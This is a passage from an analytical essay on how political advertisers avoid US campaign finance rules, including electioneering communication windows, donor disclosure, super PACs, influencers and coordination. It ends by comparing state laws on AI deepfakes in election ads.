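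The majority rejected the complaint that the rule was underinclusive because it ignored print and the internet, answering that Congress may deal with a problem one step at a time. It said one might as well object that the rule left ads 61 days before an election unregulated. The majority's point was that every line leaves something out, but a sponsor could also read the example as a way to avoid the rule.

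Eight of the nine justices upheld the reporting rules. The majority quoted the trial court, which had pointed out that sponsors who appealed to open debate often used invented names to conceal who they were. The drug industry had paid for ads by "Citizens for Better Medicare", and the brothers Charles and Sam Wyly had funded "Republicans for Clean Air".

A radio ad called "Wedding" raised the question of genuine issue ads again. Wisconsin Right to Life, a nonprofit corporation that opposes abortion, began airing it on July 26, 2004. In the ad, a pastor asks who gives the bride away, and her father responds with advice on installing drywall. An announcer then complains about delay in Washington, where a group of senators was blocking votes on judicial nominees, and asks listeners to tell Senators Feingold and Kohl to oppose the filibuster. Feingold was up for re-election and unopposed in the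 September 14 primary. Once the 30-day window before the primary opened on August 15, it would have been a crime for the group to pay for the ad from its treasury. The group asked a court for protection, lost, and kept its ads off the air.

The FEC had some evidence that the ad was aimed at Feingold. The group's PAC opposed his re-election and had made the filibuster a campaign issue, and the Senate was in recess. The ad also sent listeners to a website where they could sign up for email alerts, some of which urged a vote against him.

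In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the group by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the controlling opinion, set aside most of the FEC's evidence. He rejected a test based on the sponsor's intent because the same ad could then be lawful for one group and criminal for another. He also rejected a test based on the ad's effect because a speaker can't know that in advance. He allowed the government to apply the spending ban only to ads with "no reasonable interpretation" except as a call to elect or defeat a particular candidate. The four dissenters thought "Wedding" closely resembled the ads that *McConnell* had treated as typical electioneering. It seems reasonable to read the ad either as issue advocacy or as electioneering, and under Roberts's test that was enough for the sponsor to win.

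The FEC then wrote a safe harbor for corporate and union ads. An ad qualified if it did not mention an election, candidacy, party, opponent or voting, took no position on anyone's character or fitness for office, and either focused on a public issue or proposed a commercial transaction. The Yellowtail ad would not have qualified, because it took a position on Yellowtail's character. The case did not involve the disclaimer and reporting requirements, which continued to apply to every electioneering communication.

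The last of the three decisions was *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010, reproduced on Justia). Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a hostile documentary about Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it through cable video-on-demand within 30 days of the 2008 primaries. The Court ended the ban on independent corporate and union spending, for both express advocacy and electioneering communications, and overruled the part of *McConnell* that had upheld it.

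The category remained in use after the decision because eight justices upheld the disclaimer and reporting rules, even for the short ads that promoted the film. Citizens United had asked the Court to confine those rules to ads that amounted to an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. The majority refused because disclosure restricts speech less than a ban does, and because voters have reason to want to know who is behind an ad about a candidate shortly before an election. It left room to exempt a group that can show its donors would probably face threats or reprisals.

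| Decision | Ban on corporate and union money | Sponsor disclaimers and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| *McConnell* (2003) | Upheld for electioneering communications | Upheld |
| *Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007) | Limited to express advocacy and ads with no other reasonable reading | Not at issue, still in force |
| *Citizens United* (2010) | Struck down | Upheld for all electioneering communications |

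As the ban weakened, outside groups' spending on electioneering communications rose from $15.2 million in 2006 to $80.0 million in 2010, both midterm years. These figures come from a table by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, reprinted in *Outside Spending Groups* (2012) on the blog Politics Down and Dirty. Sponsors were evidently willing to put their names on ads and report what they spent.

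### Airing earlier and moving online

The simplest way to avoid the category is to air the ad before the window opens. The Center for Public Integrity's *Money and Democracy* calls the lack of reporting outside the windows a "disclosure gap", but nobody appears to have counted the ads that sponsors moved outside the windows. A convincing count would compare the number of ads aired just before the 60-day window opened with the number aired in the same weeks of elections before 2002. Wisconsin Right to Life's ads are not an example, because the group wanted to keep airing them during the window and stopped only when the law required it.

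This shift may be modest, since sponsors want to reach voters in October, and after 2010 an ad inside the window required only a filing and a notice.

The shift online is even harder to measure. The 2002 definition has never covered the internet, and the FEC's 2006 internet rules dealt with other parts of campaign finance law. Those rules covered ads that a sponsor paid to place on somebody else's website and exempted nearly everything else online. In March 2023, the FEC began applying updated disclaimer rules to paid ads on apps and advertising platforms as well as websites. But under these rules, a nonprofit's online ad needs a sponsor disclaimer only if it contains express advocacy or asks for contributions, so the 1976 wording test still applies to nonprofits' online ads about candidates.

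Online issue ads trigger no federal report, so the FEC has no figures for them. Total spending on online political ads is not a substitute, because it includes spending by candidates, who have also moved online to follow their audience and whom the rules cover whatever their ads say. Much online issue advertising probably falls in a coverage gap, and its sponsors may never have thought about the 2002 definition. Even so, *e*, what a sponsor loses by changing an ad to escape the rule, has fallen without any change in the law. A sponsor who gave up television in 2002 lost most of the audience, which is much less true now.

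According to the Brennan Center's *State Electioneering Communication Definitions*, 25 states have adopted their own definitions of electioneering communications, and most of those definitions cover media other than broadcasting.

### The return to express advocacy in 2012

The best evidence of avoidance comes from 2012, when a court changed the reporting rule on a known date and sponsors rewrote their ads.

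After the 2007 decision let corporations and unions buy some electioneering communications, the FEC required them to name only donors who gave "for the purpose of furthering" such ads. Other donors could stay private. Representative Chris Van Hollen sued, and on March 30, 2012, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that the FEC had no authority to narrow the statute this way. Under her ruling, sponsors would have to name everyone who had given $1,000 or more.

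*Citizens United* had given these groups an alternative. Since 2010, a corporation could lawfully buy express advocacy, and the rules for independent expenditures required only the names of donors who gave to further those expenditures. In 2003 the *McConnell* majority had thought the electioneering rules somewhat less intrusive, because they applied to gifts starting at $1,000, while the rules for independent expenditures started at $200. After Judge Jackson's ruling, the independent expenditure rules were less intrusive for any group whose donors gave without naming a purpose. An independent expenditure is by definition not an electioneering communication, so a group could avoid the electioneering rules by adding "vote against" to its ad, the kind of words Citizens for Reform had left out in 1996 to avoid reporting to the FEC.

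The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, announced on May 21 that it would make the switch. By July it had reported spending more than $1.1 million on ads in four Senate races, according to the National Law Review's *Chamber of Commerce spends big on four-state ad blitz* (2012). An investigation by the news site ThinkProgress, cited by the Center for Effective Government, found that every group but one had reworked its ads in this way. Many sponsors acted before the FEC, which took nearly four months to announce that it would enforce the stricter rule.

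Glandon (2012), in *Electioneering Communications Virtually Vanish in Wake of Van Hollen Decision*, found that sponsors reported more than 90 electioneering communications, costing $14.74 million, to the FEC between March 30 and September 11, 2010. In the same period of 2012, sponsors filed three reports, for slightly more than $200,000. Freedom Path filed one and said it had received no donations in the period. The Mayors Against Illegal Guns Action Fund filed the other two and named its donors.

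The two periods are not quite equivalent because the 60-day window opened on September 3 in 2010 and September 7 in 2012, so the earlier period included a few more days of general-election advertising. This might explain some of the difference, but hardly a fall of almost 99 percent in a year that also had a presidential race.

Spending on electioneering communications also fell sharply over the whole cycle, from about $80 million in 2010 to the $15.1 million that the FEC recorded for 2011 and 2012 together. Over the same interval, independent expenditures by people and groups other than political committees rose from $79.9 million to $300.4 million, according to other FEC data. The switch cannot account for most of that rise, because the rise is far larger than the drop in electioneering communications, and presidential years attract more money. The $65 million drop is a better, though rough,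 guide to the size of the switch.

An appeals court reversed Judge Jackson on September 18, seven weeks before the election. Express advocacy could cause tax trouble for nonprofits because it was overtly political, as the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court overturns political donor disclosure ruling* (2012) noted. Inside Political Law's *Reversing Van Hollen, D.C. Circuit Removes Important Legal Barrier* (2012) predicted that some groups would return to electioneering communications and others would stay with their new ads. The low total for electioneering communications that cycle suggests that few groups returned to them on a large scale. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because corporations no longer had to avoid express words, but they had also been free to use those words for nearly all of 2010 and still spent heavily on electioneering communications that year.

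The district court struck down the FEC's donor rule again in November 2014. The appeals court upheld the rule in January 2016, partly because it accepted that a donor to an organization may not support its ads. Almost all of the time between those rulings fell between federal elections, so they don't provide a second test of how sponsors respond.

The evidence is mixed on premise 2, that sponsors gain enough from leaving a category to bother. Sponsors rewrote their ads to avoid having to name donors, even when no ban or spending limit applied. But they had accepted the sponsor disclaimer for years, and independent expenditures carried one too. An AI label is more like the disclaimer than the donor list.

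### What the category caught, and what it cost

Suppose that Senator Lee, from the test ads, sits in the US Senate. Ad B, in which a nonprofit airs the fake video 20 days before the vote and ends with "Call Senator Lee", passed the wording test. It is still an electioneering communication if 50,000 people in her state can receive it. Between 2003 and 2007, the nonprofit would generally have had to pay for the ad through a PAC. Today it can use corporate money, but it must put its name on the ad and, once it has spent more than $10,000, file a report within 24 hours. Viewers could find out who sponsored the ad and how much the sponsor spent, but probably not who its donors were. The nonprofit would not have to disclose that the video was fake, because none of the rule's elements concerns truth or technique. If it ran the same video as a paid online ad, none of these requirements would apply.

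Ad C runs 100 days before the vote, 40 days outside the window, so the nonprofit reports nothing. If the ad ended with "Vote against Lee", the rules for independent expenditures would apply whatever the date.

The category therefore covers the kind of ad that the wording test most conspicuously missed, a televised attack in the last weeks of a campaign. If it had existed in 1996, the sponsor of the Yellowtail ad would have had to file a report within a day. Under the statute as Congress wrote it, the sponsor would also have had to name its donors of $1,000 or more, though under the FEC's 2007 reading most of them could have stayed private.

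The burden on genuine issue speech was heaviest from 2003 to 2007, when it was a crime for a corporation to air a covered ad using its own treasury funds. Roberts gave the example of a proposed Universal National Service Act, which the House considered during one of the windows. A group that named a representative in an ad about that bill would have risked prosecution, even if it had no interest in the election. Nobody knows how many ads groups gave up in those years, because researchers could code only the scripts of ads that aired.

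The burden on groups has been much smaller since 2010, although the definition still covers the same ads. *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6*, a legal briefing for nonprofits, warns that a group's ad asking viewers to "contact your Congresswoman" about a pending bill counts as an electioneering communication if it airs in her district on the first day of the window. The group can still run the ad, but it must put its name on the screen and, if it has spent enough, file a report with the FEC.

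## Moving the spending to groups the rules did not cover

A sponsor can sometimes avoid a rule without changing an ad's wording or date by having somebody else pay for the ad. The donors behind the Yellowtail ad gave to Citizens for Reform, a nonprofit that did not register as a political committee, so their names never appeared in a public filing. If Rick Hill's campaign had bought the same ad, it would have had to report the cost and name its larger donors.

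### What makes a group a political committee

Under federal law, a group becomes a political committee when it receives more than $1,000 in contributions or makes more than $1,000 in expenditures in a calendar year. Since *Buckley*, only express advocacy counts as an expenditure, and a group that no candidate controls is exempt unless its major purpose is electing candidates. A group can therefore spend millions on ads about candidates without becoming a political committee, either by leaving out explicit calls to elect or defeat them or by doing enough other work that electing candidates is not its major purpose.

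A committee has heavier duties than the sponsor of a single ad. It must register with the FEC, keep records, and file regular reports that cover all its spending and name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. Until 2010, it also could not accept more than $5,000 a year from one person, or anything from the general funds of a corporation or union.

Anyone can check the $1,000 threshold, but the major purpose test requires judgment, and officials and complainants have disagreed even about which years to look at. The complaint against American Future Fund, a nonprofit that reported spending on the 2010 elections, alleged that its major purpose in that calendar year was to elect Republicans. The FEC commissioners who voted against pursuing Americans for Job Security, another nonprofit, considered that group's entire existence, and concluded that a group may do some express advocacy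 without becoming a committee. The choice of period can decide a case. Suppose that a group spends $10 million on lobbying over five years and $8 million on elections in the sixth. Its major purpose is elections if only the last year counts, and lobbying if all six do. A federal appeals court upheld the FEC's approach in 2012, according to Jacobs (2012), in *If it walks like a duck…*

### From party soft money to super PACs

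The national parties were political committees and had to register, but the limits did not apply to their soft money because the FEC did not treat it as contributions to federal campaigns. The parties raised roughly $500 million in soft money for the 2002 elections. The 2002 Act then barred them from raising it.

In 2004, large donors turned to "527" groups, named for the section of the tax code that exempts political organizations from income tax. They included Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, which attacked John Kerry's war record, and the MoveOn.org Voter Fund, which opposed President Bush. The 527 groups that worked on federal races raised roughly $400 million. They took gifts of any size without registering as committees, on the theory that they avoided express advocacy and so made no expenditures. Their donors were still public because a 2000 law required 527 groups to report them to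 the Internal Revenue Service.

Some of these groups had misjudged the rule, and what they had presented as avoidance later looked more like a violation. In November 2004 the FEC adopted regulations on when the money a group raises counts as contributions, and it later explained them in *Political Committee Status* (2007). If a group asks donors for money to defeat a candidate, the gifts can count toward the $1,000 threshold regardless of what is in its ads. The FEC also pursued several 527 groups over their conduct in 2004, and Swift Boat Veterans paid about $300,000 to settle in December 2006, two years after the election.

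After *Citizens United* let corporations pay for express advocacy, "social welfare" nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code began buying it on a large scale. They usually avoided being classified as political committees by citing the major purpose test. They reported their election ads to the FEC but didn't have to name donors who hadn't earmarked their money for ads. Such direct spending by groups with undisclosed donors peaked at about $309 million in 2012, according to *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, a study for the Brennan Center (Massoglia, 2025).

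Super PACs, by contrast, register as political committees and name their donors. In March 2010, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 limit on donations to groups that only spend independently of candidates. The Supreme Court had just held that independent spending does not corrupt candidates, so the appeals court saw no reason to limit donations that fund it. A super PAC must follow the other committee rules but can accept donations of any size, provided that it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its ads with them. According to *$1.4 billion in dark money* (Legum, 2026), super PACs and hybrid PACs, which keep a second account for donations subject to the limits, had spent $7.4 billion on the 2026 midterms by about two weeks before the vote.

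A donor who wants to give without limit and without publicity can combine the last two vehicles, by giving to a nonprofit that passes the money to a super PAC. The super PAC's filing then names the nonprofit. Each of the four super PACs tied to party leaders in Congress has a sister nonprofit for this purpose, as the Brennan Center found, and by the end of September 2024 the four nonprofits had passed $182 million to their super PACs. Massoglia calculated that groups with undisclosed donors put $1.9 billion into the 2024 federal elections, up from $1 billion in 2020, and traced the money through these routes:

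| Route in 2024 | Amount | What FEC filings show |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to super PACs | $1.3 billion | The giver's name, but not who funded it |
| Online ads | $315 million | Mostly nothing |
| Television ads | $242 million | Mostly nothing |
| Ads and other spending reported directly | $43 million | The sponsor and the amount |

The figures for television and online ads come from ad tracking and from what some platforms choose to publish. About 320 groups accounted for $281 million of the online total and reported no spending to the FEC. Massoglia believes these groups increasingly word and time their ads to avoid the reporting rules. That may be right, but we can't tell from the totals, because many online issue ads would fall outside the rules even if their sponsors weren't trying to avoid them.

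New super PACs can also use the filing calendar to delay disclosure. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes Kentucky 4th PAC, which appeared late in a 2026 House primary, spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Thomas Massie, and did not have to name its donors until after the vote. Such a group fully meets the speaker trigger, but its disclosure comes too late for voters to use.

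### Does blocked money always reappear?

Issacharoff and Karlan predicted much of this in 1999. *Buckley* had upheld limits on contributions to candidates but forbidden limits on their spending, so candidates had an unlimited need for money and a limited supply. Issacharoff and Karlan expected further restrictions on candidates to move money to the parties, and restrictions on the parties as well to move it to outside groups. They thought this would make politics worse, because candidates and parties have to appeal to people across many issues, while a single-issue group does not.

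Their evidence included Wisconsin, where independent spending rose sharply after new contribution limits took effect in 1994. A state commission wrote that campaign money was "seeking the path of least resistance" and advised against tight limits on late gifts to candidates and parties, fearing that such limits would push more money into groups with looser rules. The timing doesn't prove that the 1994 limits caused the rise, and Wisconsin is only one state.

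The 2002 ban on party soft money offers a better test because it closed a large channel on a known date. If the strongest form of the hydraulics thesis were true, roughly the $500 million that the parties lost should have appeared elsewhere by 2004. The 527 groups active in federal races raised about $250 million more for the 2004 elections than the roughly $150 million they had raised for 2002, an increase equal to half of what the parties lost. That figure probably overstates the displacement, since 2004 had a presidential race and 2002 did not. But the true share could also be higher than half, because some soft money may have moved into channels that are harder to track.

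Issacharoff and Karlan themselves gave a reason why money might not move to outside groups. Donors often give to win favor with officeholders, and an outside ad campaign can annoy both the candidate it opposes and the candidate it is meant to help, who loses control of the message. A company that gave soft money to both parties for access had little to gain from funding an attack group.

Spending from 1998 also suggests that sponsors did not simply choose whichever kind of spending had the fewest rules. Apollonio and Carne (2005), in *Interest Group Advocacy and the Power of "Magic Words"*, reasoned that if issue ads worked as well as express advocacy, no sophisticated group would pay for both, because express advocacy meant filing reports and raising money under legal restrictions. They compared the largest buyers of independent expenditures with the 20 organizations behind nearly all the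 issue ad spending that the Brennan Center had identified. Five of the 20 had bought both, and each had spent several times more on independent expenditures. In interviews, group officials said they used the explicit words because ads with them worked better.

This is some evidence against the view that the phrases were nearly worthless to advertisers. However, the other 15 organizations bought only issue ads. One of them, the labor federation AFL-CIO, spent more than $4.5 million. A union could not legally buy express advocacy with its general funds, so a group with both a treasury and a PAC had some reason to buy both kinds of ad. Apollonio and Carne show that regulated spending continued alongside the workaround, but they can't show how much treasury money would have gone into express advocacy if the law had allowed it.

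The 2026 figures also support replying to the hydraulics thesis that displacement has been partial and most spending is still reported. Legum counted $1.4 billion from nonprofits with undisclosed donors, roughly 10 percent of the about $13.4 billion spent on the midterms by late October. The count omits ads without express advocacy that ran online, or that ran on television or radio more than 60 days before the general election. If sponsors spent as much on unreported television and online ads as in 2024, the share would be about 14 percent.

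The national share can understate how much undisclosed money goes into particular races. Petry found that 36 percent of the $49.4 million behind the super PACs supporting three leading candidates in the 2026 Texas Senate race came from groups that don't disclose their donors. Undisclosed spending is also rising. The $1.4 billion is slightly more than the $1.3 billion or so that groups with undisclosed donors gave to super PACs or reported directly over the whole 2024 cycle, even though 2026 was a midterm and Legum's count stopped before election day. The comparison is approximate because the methods differ somewhat.

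The water metaphor can mislead because it suggests a fixed amount of money moving between channels, while total spending has grown enormously. Elon Musk alone gave $436 million in the 2026 cycle, and no one knows how much he would have spent if the law had let him give it all to candidates. Large super PAC totals are consistent with displacement, but they also reflect new money that courts allowed into politics in 2010.

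### Coordination rules

Lawmakers foresaw that a candidate might ask a friendly group to run the campaign's ads, so federal law treats an ad as a contribution to the candidate if its sponsor coordinated it with the campaign. Under the FEC regulation that the Supreme Court (2026) quoted, spending is coordinated if the sponsor acts "in cooperation, consultation or concert with" a candidate, or at the candidate's request or suggestion. A coordinated ad from a corporation or super PAC is an illegal contribution, while one from a traditional PAC counts toward that PAC's limit of $5,000 per election.

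The coordination rule has its own date trigger for ads without express advocacy. Wiley Rein's *Countdown to the 2026 Midterm Election* (2026) warned clients that from August 5, 90 days before the general election, they could not coordinate any paid ad that named a federal candidate on the ballot and targeted that candidate's voters. This window covers more media than the electioneering category, including internet ads, billboards and phone banks. Coordinating express advocacy is a problem at any time of year, but before the window opens, a nonprofit can consult a candidate about an issue ad with much less risk.

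Investigators must still prove contact between the sponsor and the campaign, as the FEC's lawyers tried to do with the Yellowtail ad. But campaigns have learned to communicate without such contact. Petry writes that two Democratic candidates in the Texas Senate race reportedly posted strategies on their websites that could guide the super PACs supporting them. Since 2024, the FEC has also let candidates raise money through joint committees that pass a share to super PACs, and let campaigns and super PACs work together on canvassing.

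Political parties fit these rules awkwardly because they exist partly to help their candidates. Congress let parties coordinate spending with candidates up to a limit, which in 2026 ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800 for a Senate race, depending on the state. The Supreme Court had upheld such limits in 2001, partly to stop donors from getting around the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving a larger sum to the party, which would spend it as the candidate wished.

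On June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and struck the limits down. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion found that other rules already addressed circumvention while restricting speech less, though it did not deny that the concern was legitimate, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. Earmarking rules treat a gift to the party as a gift to the candidate if the donor directs it there, and disclosure rules let the public see who gave and what the party bought. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that a donor could now give a party as much as $500,000 to cover a candidate's expenses, while direct gifts were capped at $7,000, according to Rock Fusco Connelly's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Law That Limits Coordinated Spending*.

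The ruling makes it possible to test the hydraulics thesis in reverse, by seeing whether money returns when a restriction is lifted. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) predicts that spending power will shift back toward the national parties. If donors had been using super PACs only because the law restricted the parties, some of the money should return to the parties by 2028. But the law still limits gifts to parties and not gifts to super PACs, so the largest donors have less reason to switch.

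### Paid influencers

A sponsor can also pay an individual to speak. The Campaign Legal Center's *Campaign Finance Regulations Must Address Influencers and Streaming Platforms to Protect Voters* gives an example from the 2022 Senate race in Pennsylvania. John Fetterman's campaign paid for a video in which the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi teased his Republican opponent, Mehmet Oz, about leaving New Jersey, and the video carried no disclaimer.

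In December 2023, the FEC's six commissioners unanimously adopted a rule that left posts by paid influencers outside its disclaimer requirement. The requirement applies to online messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, app or advertising platform. As Wiley Rein's *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries* (2023) explains, paying a platform to boost a post counts as promotion, but paying the person who posts it does not. For example, a post needs a disclaimer if a campaign pays Instagram $20,000 to show it to more people, but not if the campaign gives the same $20,000 to the influencer who posts it.

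The FEC reasoned that an influencer with a free account resembles a speaker on a soapbox or a celebrity making an endorsement. Commissioners Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard voted for the rule but disagreed with this reasoning, arguing that paying influencers is a modern form of advertising. *Statement of Commissioners Ellen L. Weintraub and Shana M. Broussard* argues that people may not realize they are watching paid political content. That seems right, and the soapbox comparison is weak when a campaign has bought the speech. The campaign still has to report the payment, but a voter would need to search its filings to find it, and they may list only a marketing firm.

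The rule may also weaken the coordination rules. The FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024) notes that the definition it amended, "public communication", also affects which ads count as coordinated. A nonprofit that consulted a campaign before hiring an influencer could therefore argue that the post was not a coordinated ad, though the general rule on coordinated spending might still apply.

Petry reports that more than a quarter of digital content creators said they had been approached to promote political content during the 2024 election. Federal Trade Commission rules require influencers to disclose payments for promoting commercial products, but the rules don't apply to political messages. According to the Brennan Center, a network of paid influencers spread unfounded sexual allegations against Kamala Harris in the months before that election, and one participant reportedly made more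 than $20,000. Influencers' large, trusting audiences are reason enough to hire them, and none of this evidence shows that sponsors did so to escape the disclaimer rule. Most of these posts therefore probably fall in a coverage gap.

Concealment seems to have mattered more in Texas. In 2023, The Texas Tribune reported that the company Influenceable was quietly paying young influencers to defend the state's impeached attorney general, Ken Paxton, and to attack the legislators leading the impeachment. In June 2024, the Texas Ethics Commission voted 7–0 to make influencers disclose when they are paid for political advertising. The commission's *Adopted Rules* (2024) took effect that August and call for the words "political advertising" or a recognizable abbreviation.

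California requires a disclaimer on all paid political promotion. Several candidates for governor recruited influencers in 2026, and Tom Steyer paid one of them $100,000. Critics accused some influencers of leaving out the disclaimer, which would be a violation. Rules that cover individuals are harder to enforce because an agency can monitor a few hundred committees more easily than thousands of individuals.

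### Ads B and D, and premise 3

Ad B, the nonprofit's version that ends with "Call Senator Lee", contains no express advocacy, so its cost does not count toward the $1,000 threshold. The group must register only if it crosses the threshold in some other way and its major purpose is electing candidates. Otherwise, it must provide only the notice and report required for an electioneering communication.

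If the nonprofit instead gives the money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the ad and names the nonprofit, but the people who funded the nonprofit remain hidden. Under either arrangement, the coordination rules would treat the ad as an illegal contribution if the FEC could prove that Lee's opponent asked for it.

In ad D, the supporter who posts the video has spent nothing and belongs to no committee, so they have no federal campaign finance duties. The campaign that reposts it is a committee, but its repost needs no federal disclaimer because it is free and so not a paid ad. If the campaign had secretly paid the supporter, the post itself still wouldn't need a disclaimer under federal rules. If Lee were a member of the Texas legislature, the post would have to carry the words "political advertising". Neither the federal nor the Texas rules would require anyone to disclose that the video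 was fake.

Premise 3 is that speakers or channels outside the category are available. The record since the 1990s supports this for rules that name particular speakers. Whenever Congress or the FEC closed one vehicle, sponsors had another within an election or two. But switching had drawbacks, including less control over the message and the risk of a coordination case, and much of the blocked money apparently was not moved.

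The idea that spending will move to groups the rules don't cover applies much better to AI laws aimed at political committees, such as California's AB 2355, than to those that apply to everyone. As in campaign finance, a sponsor who wants to run a fake video without a label under a committee rule has a reason to look for a group that isn't a committee.

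## What AI election laws require and which ads they cover

No federal law specifically addresses AI in election ads, so a sponsor's duties depend on the state. In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes (realistic but false images, audio or video of people). According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 28 of those states required a disclosure. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited certain deepfakes even if they carried a warning.

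Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* counted only 29 of these laws in effect, because courts had permanently blocked laws in California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds. California then passed AB 502, which rewrote the blocked statute. The governor signed it on September 19, 2026, and an urgency clause made it apply to the November 3 election. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list of bills kept by a consumer advocacy group, shows no other state enacting a law between June and late October, so about 30 states had a law in force on election day. Four of those laws were bans, counting AB 502, which prohibits some deepfakes outright.

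Lists of the bans don't always agree. MultiState includes Oregon, but the Oregon statute requires only a disclosure.

The required disclosures also differ. Most laws require a visible or audible AI label. Colorado and Utah require details such as who made the deepfake and when, and Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* also describes laws, in states such as Montana and Virginia, that let people sue over unauthorized AI copies of their face or voice. These laws usually cover any use of a likeness, so a sponsor cannot avoid them by making an ad look less political, though some of the laws exempt campaigns.

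### Six statutes, trigger by trigger

The table compares California's two 2024 laws with those of Texas, Minnesota, Oregon and Maryland. The AB 2839 column shows the version the court blocked.

| Trigger | California AB 2355 | California AB 2839 | Texas | Minnesota | Oregon | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law does | Requires a label | Bans | Bans | Bans | Requires a label | Bans |
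| Technique | AI | Any digital creation or editing | None named | "Technical means" | AI or similar digital technology | AI or other digital tools |
| Realism | Seems authentic to a reasonable person | Same | "Appears to depict" a real person | Same as AB 2355 | Same as AB 2355 | Looks or sounds genuine |
| What the media depicts | Anything | Candidates, officials, voting equipment | A real person | An individual | An individual | A person |
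| Speaker | Committees | Anyone | Whoever makes the video and has it published | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| State of mind | None | Knowing or reckless falsity | Intent to deceive and to affect the election | Knowing or reckless, with intent to affect the election | Intentional manipulation | Knowing or reckless, with an aim such as swaying votes |
| Dates | None | From 120 days before | Last 30 days | 90 days before a party convention, or once absentee voting starts | None | None |
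| Medium | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Video | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
| Contest | State and local | Federal, state and local | State | Federal, state and local | Candidates and ballot measures | Voting decisions and ballot petitions |

AB 2355 is the closest of the six to campaign finance law. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 84514* requires a "committee" that "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" an ad with realistic AI material to include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." The law doesn't apply to speakers that aren't committees, but California defines a committee more broadly than federal law does. Any person or group that spends $1,000 in a year on independent expenditures is a committee, whatever its major purpose. A nonprofit that wants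 to avoid the label therefore has to keep its ads from urging a particular election result.

The formatting rules in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) also weaken the label on still and animated images online. When an outside committee posts an AI image from its own social media account, it may put the AI label on the account's header photo instead of on the post. Someone who sees the image in a feed would see no label unless they opened the profile. Video ads, however, must carry the label themselves.

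Oregon's law borrows its category from campaign finance law and names no particular speaker. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024) requires a disclosure on a "campaign communication", meaning one "in support of or in opposition to a clearly identified candidate or measure". It takes the meaning of that phrase from *ORS 260.005*, where the phrase helps to define an independent expenditure. Legislators dropped the spending threshold in the borrowed definition, so a fake that costs nothing to post can count, but the message must still support or oppose a candidate or measure. A parallel definition in Oregon's sponsor-disclaimer law, printed in the *2019 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2019), covers messages that, taken as a whole, "could only be interpreted" as advocacy. If the AI law works the same way, a sponsor could argue that "Call Senator Lee" can reasonably be read as something other than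 advocacy.

Louisiana's June 2026 law requires an AI warning on certain messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. If courts take that to mean explicit urging, a sponsor could avoid the label by ending an ad with the kind of line that Citizens for Reform used in Montana in 1996. The law also excludes candidates for federal office. A violation that damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters can bring up to two years in prison.

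### Dates, media and contests

Date windows are the feature that state AI election laws most obviously borrow from the 2002 federal law. Texas has one of the shortest. Its *Election Code* makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election. Minnesota bans deepfakes in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and again once absentee voting has begun for a primary or general election.

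Maryland's 2026 ban applies all year, and neither AB 2355 nor Oregon's law has a date trigger, so a sponsor cannot avoid these laws by releasing a fake early. But the laws also apply when few voters are paying attention, which can make them harder to defend in court. Maryland instead limited its ban by requiring actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The statute does not define that harm, and misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically qualify.

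The Texas law covers only video, which excludes a cloned voice in a robocall. It applies only to someone who both creates the video and causes its publication, which seems to leave out a person who shares someone else's fake. Digital Watch reported that the law is limited to state-level races, but that limit is not in the deepfake provision and must come from elsewhere in the law.

In 2025, Texas legislators tried to close some of these loopholes. One bill would have extended the ban from video to images, audio and text, and *H.B. No. 401* would have deleted the 30-day window. Another bill would have required political ads to disclose AI use or substantial alteration. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it passed the House but stalled in the Senate. One version of the disclosure proposal applied to "political advertising" and set a $100 spending threshold, so it would have used two triggers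 from campaign finance law.

### Technique and realism

Campaign finance law has no equivalent of the technique trigger, the condition that an ad be made with AI. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that if legislators define AI narrowly, a dishonest sponsor can tell the same lie with a different tool, while a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing and even autocomplete.

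This dilemma is real for AB 2355, which applies only if someone used AI. The other statutes in the table mostly avoid it. Oregon covers AI "or similar digital technology", Minnesota covers any fake whose production was "substantially dependent upon technical means", and Texas names no technique. A sponsor who switches from an AI tool to conventional editing software is still covered by all three. Hiring an impersonator would avoid the Minnesota and Oregon statutes, because both exempt fakes that depend on a person's own ability to imitate someone.

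Legislators use the second new trigger, realism, to exclude ordinary editing. In Minnesota, a deepfake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that someone said or did something that never happened. AB 2355 applies to AI-made material that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic", or to alterations that would give viewers a fundamentally different understanding. It expressly excludes cropping, resizing and color edits. These tests address much of the concern about photo editing, but they require a judgment about how people would see the ad, whereas a sponsor can check a date-based trigger against a calendar.

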